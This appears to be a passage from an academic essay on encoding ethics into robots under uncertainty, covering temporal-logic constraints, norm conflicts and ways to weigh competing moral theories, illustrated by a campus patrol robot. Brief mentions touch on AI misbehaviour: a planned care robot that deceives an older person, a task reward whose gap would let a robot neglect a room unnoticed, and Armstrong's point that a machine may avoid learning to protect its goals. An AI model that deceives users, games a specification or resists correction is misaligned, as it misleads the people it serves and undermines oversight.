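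Once designers have set limits for each belief, the robot's behavior depends mostly on the threshold of 1/6, which came from comparing penalties rather than from any idea of a mean. The simple limits on frequency may be more useful as an alarm. An operator usually can't check who needed help, but can easily count approaches. If a robot that normally stops for 17 people in 100 suddenly stops for 2 or for 60, either the campus has changed or something is wrong with the robot.

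Someone also has to decide how attentive a robot should be, and a care home may want a different level of attentiveness from a campus. In a simulated elder-care home, researchers changed how a robot behaved towards a resident by tuning its character, then consulted ethicists to find shortcomings in its responses. Such tuning lets each place choose its own standard, but a short-staffed care home could also use it to make the robot less patient, so it would help if residents and their families could see the settings.

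### Can anyone write virtue down?

Both encodings face an objection from within virtue ethics. *Virtue Ethics for Robots* (2014) contrasts virtue ethics with principle-based approaches such as Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and appeals to human rights. Many virtue ethicists doubt that principles could ever capture what a virtuous person knows. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. A lookup table of exemplary actions and a pair of numerical limits are both codes that a planner applies mechanically, and the hurried guard and the freezing night are cases where doing so seems wrong.

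One reply is that a machine could learn virtue from experience without anyone writing it down. In the work behind *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), artificial agents learn virtuous dispositions in a simulated tragedy of the commons, where each agent gains by taking more of a shared resource but all suffer if everyone does. Such learning may well pick up distinctions that no designer could put into words. But the designers still have to define what counts as doing well. They also lose much of the appeal of constraints, because nobody can read the agent's standard and check it before the robot is deployed.

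Hursthouse replies that virtue ethics does offer rules, such as "do what is honest" and "don't do what is cruel". These help people who already understand honesty and cruelty. A planner can use them only after someone has defined cruelty in terms of states and actions, a step McDowell thought would fail.

A more modest reply is that designers don't need to codify the whole of virtue. Aristotle held that some acts, such as murder and theft, have no mean and are always wrong. Kicking sleepers to find out whether they respond is similarly always wrong. Designers can forbid such acts outright, even if they can't write a formula for kindness. A patrol robot that can only pass, approach, look again or call a guard also has far fewer options than a person, so a rough code may be good enough in most cases.

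The objection is harder to answer when it concerns what the robot notices. The model of the bench has two states, "needs help" and "resting". A student lying there in protest, or a child playing hide-and-seek, fits neither. A virtuous guard would see at once that the usual question didn't apply, but the robot will assign each of them a probability of needing help and act on it. Better exemplars or limits wouldn't correct this, because both apply only to the states the designers thought to include.

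## Obligations and prohibitions that extend over time

Many of a patrol robot's duties depend on order or timing, which a table of exemplary actions or a list of forbidden states doesn't record by itself. A campus might require its robot to approach a person within three time steps after they show distress, or to stay out of a building until the fire alarm stops. Whether the robot has complied with either rule depends on what happened earlier.

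### A rule as a formula and as a counter

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. A formula describes an endless sequence of steps:

- X p: p is true at the next step;
- F p: p is true now or at some later step;
- G p: p is true now and at every later step;
- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step until then.

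With ∨ for "or", the rule about distress is

G( distress → (X approach ∨ XX approach ∨ XXX approach) )

An algorithm can turn any LTL formula into an automaton, a device with a finite number of states that moves between them based on the facts at each step. For one person on a bench, this rule needs five states.

| Automaton state | Next state if the robot approaches | Next state if it does not |
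|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 3 steps left | Clear | 2 steps left |
| 2 steps left | Clear | 1 step left |
| 1 step left | Clear | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken |

Wherever the table leads to "clear", new distress at that step leads to "3 steps left" instead. New distress while the count is running doesn't reset it, because the older deadline comes first.

The planner then works with pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the world and q is the state of the automaton:

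T×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

Here L(s′) is the set of facts that are true in s′, and δ gives the automaton's next state. The rule about sequences is now a ban on every pair in which q is "broken", so the linear program for forbidden states can enforce it. This makes the model larger, and a campus with 10,000 states becomes one with 50,000 pairs. Each bench also needs its own automaton, because approaching one person does not help another, and five benches multiply the number of states by 5⁵, or 3,125.

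A duty to help someone in distress needs a deadline. Without one, the rule would be G(distress → F approach), and no finite record can show a violation, since a robot that has ignored someone for an hour may still approach later. A planner can enforce this rule by requiring the automaton to return to "clear" infinitely often, but an operator could never identify a violation from the night's log.

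### When the robot is unsure whether the duty has begun

In the formula, "distress" could mean that the sensor has reported distress or that the person actually needs help, and the two meanings produce very different rules. Suppose the robot has one distress report and at each step can either take another sensor reading or approach the person.

If the report triggers the duty, the robot always knows how many steps it has left, but it must approach the person whatever the later evidence shows. In 45 per cent of cases, the next two reports are both "no distress", which lowers the robot's belief that the person needs help to 0.04. The robot must still disturb someone who is almost certainly asleep.

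If the need itself triggers the duty, the robot must keep a belief over pairs of world state and automaton state. After the first report, there is a 0.47 chance that the count is running and a 0.53 chance that the automaton is still at "clear". The robot can look for two steps and leave the third for an approach. If it stays away only when both readings are "no distress", it breaks the rule with probability 0.02 and wakes a sleeper with probability 0.10. Approaching at once would never break the rule, but would wake a sleeper with probability 0.53.

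The deadline is also uncertain, because it depends on when the person fell ill. If someone fell ill two steps before the robot arrived, the robot has only one step left to respond. If they fell ill an hour ago, the deadline passed before the robot did anything. Designers would do better to start the count when the robot first has evidence of the illness.

One way to do that is to write the rule in terms of the robot's belief. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* uses a variant of LTL to describe the estimated distribution over states, and combines it with the MDP whose states are beliefs. At the bench, such a rule might require that whenever the belief in need rises above 1/6, the robot must within three steps either approach or bring the belief back below 1/6. The robot can always tell whether it has complied. But a single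 contrary report brings the belief down to 0.165, just low enough to end the duty, so the designers might want a lower threshold for ending it than for starting it.

### A clinic robot that learns its rules

Li, Cai and Xiao applied temporal logic to ethics under partial observability in *Reinforcement learning-based motion planning in partially observable environments under ethical constraints* (2025). Their robot learns by trial and error and doesn't know the transition or observation probabilities, so it can't compute a belief by Bayes' rule and uses memory instead.

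The learning method comes from *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks*, in which Li, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the robot's last five observations and the last three states of the automaton. If the robot doesn't know the formula, the network instead receives the last three labels, such as "equipment room". The network estimates the value of each action and includes a long short-term memory, a component that carries information from one step to the next. On a 10 × 10 grid, the robot observed its true cell 90 per cent of the time and a neighbouring cell otherwise. Training on the tasks with temporal rules took 15,000 episodes of 600 steps.

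Memory of this kind is practical, but a window of five observations discards anything older, whereas a belief retains the effect of earlier observations. Designers also can't get a probability from the network to compare with a 5 per cent threshold.

The ethical simulation takes place in a clinic on a 4 × 4 grid, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, describe in detail. The robot senses only walls, hallways, doors and windows around it, so different cells can look the same. It moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips sideways. Each move costs 0.1, and reaching an accepting state of the automaton earns 1. The task is

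GF( Equip ∧ F((a ∨ c) ∧ F Chrg) ) ∧ G ¬S

Again and again, the robot must visit the equipment room, then treatment room a or c, then the charger, and it must never enter the storage room S. The waste bin has a 10 per cent chance of containing hazardous medical waste, which the robot should take to a disposal point at the front desk (FD). The designers write this norm in two ways:

- As a hard constraint, it is part of the formula: G(Waste → X FD).
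- As a soft constraint, it is part of the reward: once the robot has detected the waste, each move before disposal costs an extra 0.01.

For the soft constraint, Xiao and colleagues show a learning curve and two sample paths. Without waste, the robot goes from room d to the equipment room, then to room c and the charger. With waste, it follows nearly the same route, then takes the waste to the front desk. They don't report what share of the waste the robot disposes of or the usual delay, and they refer readers to the original article for the hard constraint.

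The soft penalty is very small. Postponing disposal for ten moves incurs the same penalty as making one ordinary move. With a discount factor of 0.98, which Li and colleagues used in their grid tests, the total penalty for carrying the waste forever would be 0.5, half the reward for reaching one accepting state. The soft norm is a weak duty rather than a permission, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, because a permission would let the robot ignore the waste without penalty.

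The hard constraint has a different problem. Taken literally, X FD requires the robot to be at the front desk one step after it detects the waste, and even from an adjacent cell it would fail to get there one time in ten. The formula may work if the automaton advances only at labelled places, so that "next" means the next labelled place. A clearer version would use "until" to forbid the robot from visiting any treatment room, equipment room or charger before it reaches the front desk.

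The task formula also has a gap, because a robot that always served room c and never room a would satisfy it. Both sample paths go to room c. The reward is the same for either room, so nobody would notice from it that room a was being neglected.

Xiao and colleagues say that the automaton guarantees compliance with hard constraints. However, those constraints influence the learner only through the reward for accepting states. Breaking a prohibition leads to a state from which no more reward is available. This is a strong incentive to comply but not a guarantee, especially for a robot that sometimes slips sideways. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may enter a forbidden cell by accident.

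The most important limitation for a patrol robot is that the labels are always correct. The clinic robot may be unsure which hallway it is in, but it always knows whether the bin contains hazardous waste. In the bench example, the equivalent would be someone telling the patrol robot whether the person needs help. The simulations therefore show that a robot can learn temporal duties while uncertain about its position, but they do not test what it would learn if it were uncertain about the morally relevant fact.

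### Suspending a norm at a price

A robot may be unable to obey two temporal norms together. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) handle such conflicts by letting the robot suspend a norm for a step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. During that step, the automaton that tracks the norm stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, using a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

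They tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms: keep all rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and don't let humans be injured (40,000).

| Situation | Choice and its cost | Rejected option and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle that would damage the robot | Wait three steps for it to dry: 2.97 | Vacuum it: 200 |
| Broken glass, no way to warn the human | Vacuum it: 200 | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001 |
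| Broken glass, warning possible | Warn the human and leave it: 103.96 | Vacuum it: 200 |

In the last case, 100 of the cost comes from leaving the room dirty for ever, and 3.96 from the 80 per cent chance of interrupting a phone call. The 100 depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.999, it would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less than present ones.

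The weights give only a partial guarantee against injury. Suspending the three lesser norms forever would carry a penalty of 20,600, which is less than the penalty for a certain and immediate injury, so no combination of them could outweigh one. But a 0.2 per cent risk of injury carries a penalty of only 80, and the robot would accept that risk rather than give up cleaning for good. Designers who find this unacceptable need a separate limit on the risk of injury.

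A planner can guarantee compliance only with norms that the robot is able to keep. The human in the simulation makes new messes, so "always keep all rooms clean" has zero probability of success under every policy. A planner that maximised this probability would score a diligent robot the same as one that never left its dock. With weights, the robot cleans for as long as it can and suspends the norm while it recharges. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, combine hard and soft constraints in one agent and find that how it tries to comply depends on whether the designers frame a norm as a duty or in terms of consequences. It seems sensible to keep hard formulas for prohibitions, such as the ban on entering the storage room, and to put weights on standards that the robot is bound to miss at times.

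The method needs full knowledge of the state, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. After each step, the robot also recalculates which norms are best treated as having been suspended in the past. This helps it recover from unlucky outcomes, but an operator who wants to know why it neglected a norm would need a log of which norms it was treating as suspended at the time.

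### Duties that begin with a violation

Suppose the patrol robot must never wake a sleeper, and must apologise at the next step if it does:

G ¬wake ∧ G(wake → X apologise)

Once the robot has woken someone, this formula is false whatever happens next. The automaton stays at "broken", so a planner that maximises the chance of satisfying the formula rates apologising and driving off equally. Philosophers call the duty to apologise a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after the agent has violated another duty. Dropping the ban on waking people would solve this problem, but the robot could then wake anyone as long as it apologised.

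Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, trace the difficulty to using "always" for "ought". If p is always true, then p is true now, but agents often fail to do what they ought to do. "Always p" also contradicts "not p", and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including that the robot should drive off. Neufeld likewise argues in a doctoral dissertation that learning under LTL constraints is inadequate because LTL is too limited for reasoning about norms.

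Separate penalties handle the simple case, in which a robot should not wake a sleeper but should apologise if it does. If the penalty is 2 for waking someone and 1 for not apologising afterwards, the total is 0 for leaving the sleeper alone, 2 for waking them and apologising, and 3 for waking them and driving off. The method of Kasenberg and Scheutz works similarly, since a robot that suspends the ban on waking for one step is still subject to the rule about apologising. This is an advantage of weights over a single hard formula.

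Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning*, found that agents learned unchanging norms successfully but had significant trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations and with norms that changed. Part of the reason may be that an agent that has learned not to wake people gets little practice at apologising for it. A robot also can't tell when it should make amends if it never learns whether the person it passed needed help.

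Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a deontic logic, a logic of obligations, in which an agent ought to ensure something if all of its best available actions ensure it. A conditional version covers what the agent ought to do once something has gone wrong. They also prove how obligations carry over in time. For example, someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today, ought to go tomorrow. The automaton carries an obligation forward in the same way when its count goes from three steps to two.

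Their program checks whether a model of a system has a given obligation, and they ran it on a controller for motorway driving. They also translated part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars, into the logic and found that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident. Adjusting weights and watching simulations seems unlikely to reveal this flaw. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) covers verifying and updating policies that agents have learned.

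This logic is of little practical use to robot designers, though. If the person's hidden condition is treated as outside the robot's control, like the choices of other agents, the robot is obliged neither to pass nor to approach, as with the subjective "ought" of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, so designers would still need probabilities to get an answer.

### Who writes the rules

All of these methods start from rules that someone has already written. Robots could instead infer rules from what people do, but *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* points out that observed behaviour may be a compromise between conflicting norms. For example, if a guard walks past a sleeping person to reach a fire, a robot should not conclude that sleeping people don't matter.

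Another option is to have a language model draft the rules. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which a user supplies a planning problem and broad principles, such as beneficence or privacy. The language model proposes specific rules and explains each one. The user can edit, add or delete rules, and rates the importance of their good and bad features from 1 to 5. The model then writes the rules as code, which the user also reviews, and a conventional planner treats them as costs on actions. The last page shows the resulting plan next to the one the planner would have produced without ethical rules.

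In an earlier evaluation with a DeepSeek model, the generated rules had an average similarity score of 0.82, and code generation succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. Newer models would probably do better. But the similarity score is a weak test of ethical quality, because "approach if there is distress" and "do not approach if there is distress" share nearly all their words.

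Human review is therefore essential, but it may be difficult. Reviewers can correct a bad rule more easily than they can notice a missing one, although comparing the two plans should help. They also need to read planning code, which Zhong and colleagues admit the intended users probably cannot do. The prototype comes without a user study, so nobody yet knows how many errors reviewers would catch.

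The planner also assumes that the state and the effect of every action are known. A reviewer could approve the rule "approach anyone in distress within three steps" without deciding whether distress means a sensor report, a real need or a belief above some threshold. For a patrol robot, the reviewer would have to address that question explicitly.

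## Several ethical frameworks at once, and doubt about which is right

Each rule so far has come from a single ethical framework, but people at a university that buys a patrol robot may not agree on one. The security office may care most about helping people in need, while the student union may care most about leaving people undisturbed, and some of them may doubt their own view. Designers can require the robot to satisfy every framework, rank the frameworks, or weight each one by its moral credence, which is how confident people are in it.

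Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, separates two reasons for using several ethical frameworks. Some people think that one moral theory is correct but don't know which. Others, including Yaacov, are pluralists, who think that conflicting moral positions can all be acceptable in the same case. If a theory is given a value of 0.6, the first group can read this as the probability that the theory is correct, but pluralists can only treat it as a weight, which no discovery would raise to 1.

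### When every framework must agree

Under theory A, the penalties for misjudging the person on the bench are the ones used so far, 10 for passing someone in need and 2 for disturbing someone at rest. Under theory B, which puts more weight on leaving people alone, they are 2 and 6. The robot should approach when its belief that the person is in need exceeds 1/6 under A, as before, or 3/4 under B.

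| Reports so far | Belief in need | Theory A: passing / approaching | Theory B: passing / approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 / 1.80 | 0.20 / 5.40 |
| Distress | 0.47 | 4.71 / 1.06 | 0.94 / 3.18 |
| Distress, then no distress | 0.165 | 1.65 / 1.67 | 0.33 / 5.01 |
| Distress twice | 0.88 | 8.77 / 0.25 | 1.75 / 0.74 |

Suppose each theory permits only the action with the lower expected penalty, and the robot has to satisfy both. After one distress report, theory A permits only approaching and theory B permits only passing, so a robot that must act immediately has no permitted action.

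If the robot can take another reading, the same action becomes better under both theories, even though they still assign different penalties to each mistake. A second distress report makes approaching better under both, and a report of no distress makes passing better under both. The extra reading also lowers the expected penalty, from 1.06 to 1.05 under A and from 0.94 to 0.51 under B.

When the robot has no time to look, designers could loosen both theories' limits until some action qualifies. Approaching qualifies first, at a limit of 3.18, because passing needs 4.71 to satisfy A. But this result assumes that a penalty of 1 under A is as bad as a penalty of 1 under B. If B's penalties were twice as large, approaching would need a limit of 6.35 and passing would qualify first.

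In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object that ethically compliant systems may find no moral policy. Nashed and colleagues see this as a benefit, because it gives designers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. They seem right about the time before deployment, but a robot that is already deployed has to choose some action, even if that action is standing still.

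### Frameworks that need a list of who counts

Designers can't write down some theories until they have decided whose interests matter. Nashed and colleagues call the agents that deserve moral consideration the moral community, and they add frameworks that require an explicit model of it. The model gives each member i a set of possible states and a value function, which measures how well that member can expect to fare. Let Vᵢ(s) be member i's expected value when the robot is in state s, and Vᵢ(s, a) the expected value after the robot takes action a. Two of the principles are:

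- Golden Rule: Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(s, π(s)) ≤ τ for every state s and member i. No action may make anyone worse off by more than the tolerance τ.
- Act utilitarianism: Σᵢ Vᵢ(s, π(s)) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ Vᵢ(s, a) − τ for every state s. The total value after each action must be within τ of the best available total.

Another principle draws on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose as if they did not know their own circumstances. The designers choose which features to put behind the veil, such as which lane a car is in. The robot's prospects must then be within τ of those of any member whose situation differs only in those features.

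Nashed and colleagues tested these principles on a simulated car where two lanes merge. The car could let another car in or continue. With a tolerance of 1, the best policy under act utilitarianism always let the other car in, and the best policy under the Golden Rule always continued. No policy satisfied the veil of ignorance, so none could satisfy all three principles.

When they replaced the model of how the car's moves affected other cars with a uniform guess, always continuing became the best policy under both the Golden Rule and act utilitarianism, at every tolerance. The constraints were still in place but no longer restrained the car. A uniform guess about where the other cars were had the opposite effect under the Golden Rule, which then permitted no policy at any tolerance below 60. Designers therefore can't assume that a robot with a poor model of other people will be cautious.

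Listing the community's members explicitly makes omissions easier to see. For example, if the patrol robot's community contains only the person on the bench, the robot gives no weight to someone at the far gate who has to wait while it stops.

### Ranking frameworks and values

Under a strict ranking, a lower framework matters only when the options tie under all the higher ones. If A ranks above B, the robot at the bench consults B only when its belief is exactly 1/6, which will almost never happen. Designers can give B more influence by treating small differences as ties. If a difference of 0.05 under A counts as a tie, then after one distress report and one report of no distress, the options tie under A and the robot passes because B favours passing.

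Yaacov objects that systems that hold several theories but apply only one to each decision in effect use a single theory. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, planned such a robot, in which the context and a simulated moral emotion, such as empathy, would determine whether a utilitarian, Kantian or Rossian framework dominated. Their test cases included deliberately losing a game to a child and using deception to spare an older person frustration while sorting pills.

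Yaacov's counterexample involves an elder-care robot whose resident is confused, distressed and fighting off essential treatment. Concern for consequences favours sedation, while respect for autonomy and the need to keep the resident's trust count against it. The robot gives a minimal dose, guides him gently and reassures him. This is a good answer, but it depends on having actions that can be taken in degrees. A robot that can only pass or approach cannot compromise, however well it deliberates, so designers may do more good by adding an action, such as calling a guard, than by refining the ethical theories.

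Designers can also rank kinds of effect. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, attach several moral values to an MDP. The designers class each value as positive, negative or neutral, and each transition may promote or demote it. The planner first finds the policies with the least harm, and from these it picks the one that does the most good. It measures harm as

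harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired, with ε between 0 and 1

The last term stops repair from fully cancelling a harm. In one example, the first policy causes 1 unit of harm, the second causes 2 and repairs 1, and the third causes 2 and repairs none but does the most good. They rank in that order, from best to worst. For the duty to apologise after waking someone, this works better than a single temporal formula because repair still improves the robot's record. It is also quite lenient. With ε = 0.1, waking ten people and apologising to each counts the same as waking one person without apologising.

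Stojanovski and colleagues leave ranking the values themselves to later work. If abandonment and disturbance each count as one unit of harm, the robot should pass after one distress report, as it did when it minimised the chance of breaking any prohibition.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank values in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the relative importance of two moral considerations can change with the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a promise may outweigh someone's welfare when less is at stake. The relative importance of sleep and safety also seems to depend on the situation. A slight chance that someone needs a blanket doesn't obviously justify waking them, even if safety generally matters more than sleep.

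### Weighing by credence, and the problem of units

Suppose the university's credence is 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. The simplest policy is to follow the more likely theory, B, so the robot passes after one distress report. This policy ignores how much worse the wrong action is under each theory. Passing instead of approaching adds 3.65 to the expected penalty under A, while approaching instead of passing adds only 2.24 under B.

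A credence-weighted penalty takes both into account:

- passing: 0.4 × 4.71 + 0.6 × 0.94 = 2.45
- approaching: 0.4 × 1.06 + 0.6 × 3.18 = 2.33

The robot should now approach. But suppose the designers had written B's penalties as 4 and 12 instead of 2 and 6. B would still recommend the same action at every belief, because doubling all its penalties doesn't change how it ranks the actions. The weighted penalties, however, would become 3.01 for passing and 4.24 for approaching, so the robot should pass. Increasing B's penalties by only 9 per cent is enough to reverse the choice.

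B does not determine which units are right. If a theory only ranks actions, including risky ones, multiplying its values by any positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the judgements of utilitarianism and rule-based theories may be fundamentally incomparable.

Weighing ethical frameworks against each other is harder than weighing ethics against the task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues knew that the ethical objective should take priority over the task, so they could look for a weight that makes every optimal policy ethical. Designers choosing between two ethical frameworks have no such target.

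Ecoffet and Lehman mention the possibility of inferring a common scale from what people would do when unsure which framework is right. Suppose that, after one distress report, an ethicist would approach if the credence in B were below 0.8 and would be indifferent at 0.8. B's penalties should then be multiplied by about 0.41. This works only if people's answers are consistent from case to case.

Even on a shared scale, a theory given very little credence can dominate the decision because its stakes are enormous, a problem known as fanaticism. For example, a third theory with a credence of only 0.01 but a penalty of 1,000 for waking a sleeper would add 5.3 to the weighted penalty for approaching, more than A and B add together.

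### Votes in place of sums

Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle they call proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. They tested two voting methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

In Nash voting, each theory has a sub-agent with a fixed budget of votes. At every step, the sub-agents vote for or against each action, the system multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. A sub-agent may save votes for a later decision that matters more under its theory.

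When there was only one decision, neither sub-agent had any reason to save votes, so the more probable theory won whether the trolley threatened a few people or many. With two decisions in a row, the number of people at risk began to affect the outcome. Nash voting also failed to produce compromises. In one scenario, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Diverting is second best under both theories when many people are at risk, but Nash voting almost never chose it. Training was often unstable as well.

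Variance voting removes the tactics. It puts each theory's values on a common scale by dividing by their typical spread:

vote for a = Σᵢ Cᵢ [ Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s) ] / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected future value of action a under that theory, and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the available actions. The spread σᵢ is the square root of the variance across actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Doubling a theory's units doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the vote stays the same.

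Suppose the three-option scenario is treated as a single decision, with ten people on the main track and equal credences. Diverting the trolley, the compromise option, wins with a vote of 0.49, against −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing.

In the bench example, the result depends on which situations go into the average. If the designers consider only the decision after one distress report, each theory's two values become +1 and −1, and the robot follows the likelier theory and passes by. If they average over both possible first reports, the robot approaches unless the credence in B is above 0.80. Most people on benches are asleep, so the usual stakes are high under B, and a case in which the person may well need help counts as minor under B but major under A. This seems a sensible way to compare the theories, but a busier campus or a different sensor would change the averages, and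 possibly the verdict, even if both theories stayed the same.

Options that nobody would choose can also change the result of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" action that was terrible under both theories, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing. The new action greatly widened the spread of the utilitarian values, so normalizing them shrank the differences between the other actions. In a single decision with ten people at risk, utilitarianism would need a credence of about 0.77 to win, up from 0.5. A patrol robot's list of actions may well include one such as driving into the bench, and a programmer who removed it could change how the robot treats sleepers.

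Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable, because Kenneth Arrow proved that if a voting system without randomness respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, a single voter decides everything. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does not.

These methods matter little at the bench if the robot can take another reading. Taking one more reading, then the action that both theories favour given the result, has a credence-weighted penalty of 0.72. Under each theory separately, this plan is better than acting at once, so it is the better choice whatever units the theories use.

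### Credences that change with the situation

Credences in ethical frameworks usually come from thinking about general cases or from surveys of ethical preferences. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a robot should adjust them to the situation. Predicting consequences takes time and information, so a robot that lacks both should rely less on utilitarianism. Rules deserve less credence in situations their makers didn't foresee, such as when a park's ban on vehicles would keep out an ambulance.

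Their example is a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a scarce stock of insulin in the left-hand room. The initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule-based theory. The robot can't reliably predict whether the blockade will last, so for the left-hand room they multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 and rescale both credences to sum to 1, which lowers the utilitarian credence to 0.13. For the right-hand room it stays at 0.6.

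Separate credences for each action can lead a robot to choose an action that is worse under every theory it considers. In a second version of the example, act utilitarianism gives the left-hand room a value of 1 and the right-hand room 0, and a theory that mixes rules with calculation gives them 4 and 3, so the left-hand room is better under both. But after adjustment, the left-hand room has a weighted value of 2.2 and the right-hand room has 2.61, so the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of methods.

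They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. But this comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. The departmental rates were the better guide to how Berkeley treated women, and they correspond here to the verdicts of the separate theories, which agree on the left-hand room.

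A robot that plans with a POMDP can also represent doubt about the facts within the POMDP, which is better than adjusting its credence in an ethical theory. If it doesn't know whether the blockade will last, its belief should give both possibilities some weight, which lowers the expected utilitarian value of saving the insulin. Similarly, if the sensor works poorly one night, that is a reason to change the observation function rather than to lower the credence in theory A. Adjusting the credence makes more sense when the robot has the information but no time to work out what follows from it.

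### Judging a choice by how it would look afterwards

Kolker and colleagues avoid sums of penalties across theories. Their multi-moral Markov decision process adds to an ordinary MDP with a time limit:

- a set of moral theories;
- a set of moral considerations, which may be numbers, such as welfare, or true-or-false facts, such as whether anyone has broken the law;
- a ranking of the theories that allows ties.

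To compare policies, they adapt Sven Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, in which people imagine looking back on a decision from each way it might turn out. For every policy and every possible course of events, the program creates an argument that the policy was right. An argument for a rival policy defeats it under a given theory if two things hold:

- the rival's course of events turned out better under that theory;
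- the rival policy already had the better prospects under that theory when the agent chose.

The second condition prevents blame for mere bad luck. A theory can't defeat an argument if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy that the argument supports. A policy's non-acceptability is the probability that it ends in an outcome whose argument has been defeated, added up over the theories. The planner picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

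At the bench after one distress report, with A and B tied, passing is open to criticism under A if the person needed help (probability 0.47), and approaching is open to criticism under B if the person was resting (probability 0.53). The robot should therefore pass, since passing is less likely to be open to criticism. Doubling B's units doesn't change this result, which is an advantage. But raising A's penalty for abandoning someone from 10 to 10,000 doesn't change it either, because the method uses only the ranking of outcomes, not the size of the differences between them.

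(The printed formula counts every defeating argument, which gives odd results. If the robot had two equally good ways of approaching and the planner kept both, the score for passing would be 1.88 and the score for approaching 1.06, so the robot would approach merely because there were two ways to do it.)

The first stage of the search uses a method based on AO*, an algorithm that explores only the promising parts of a decision graph. It discards a policy if another does at least as well on every consideration and better on at least one. If the robot also has a task, this stage also discards policies whose expected cost exceeds a budget. The second stage compares the remaining policies by retrospection and breaks ties by cost.

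Kolker and colleagues tested this on a standard dilemma. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He can wait for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. The delivery is 200 minutes away. For every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Hal can also leave money for Carla.

| Theories and their ranking | Choice | Non-acceptability |
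|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, tied | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both welfares and a ban on stealing, all tied | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare tied with a ban on stealing without compensation, then Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

An "absolute" ban on stealing doesn't stop Hal from stealing if it is ranked equally with the other theories. It only raises the score, so designers who want the ban to stop him have to rank it first. Kolker and colleagues attribute part of the lower score in the last row to compensation, but that row also moves Carla's welfare to second place, so the table doesn't show how much of the decrease is due to compensation.

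Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a problem with 286 combinations of state and time, but the search had to examine 243 of them. With two possible outcomes at each of twenty steps, a single policy can lead to about a million different sequences of events. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory required to grow exponentially, and they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

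It does not handle hidden states, because a policy takes the current state and time as input. Designers could use beliefs as states, but this would add another source of exponential growth.

### Making the right ethics part of the hidden state

A POMDP can also represent uncertainty about what is right. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) assume that there is one true ethical utility function and make it part of the hidden state. The agent then has a belief about what is right, just as it has a belief about where it is. Asking a person becomes an action, and the answer is an observation. The planner asks when it expects the answer to improve its later decisions enough to justify asking.

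Stuart Armstrong had earlier shown that a machine whose goals change as it learns may have a reason to avoid learning. Abel and colleagues prevent this by keeping the goal fixed and changing only the agent's estimate of it, so ignoring information doesn't make the goal any easier to achieve.

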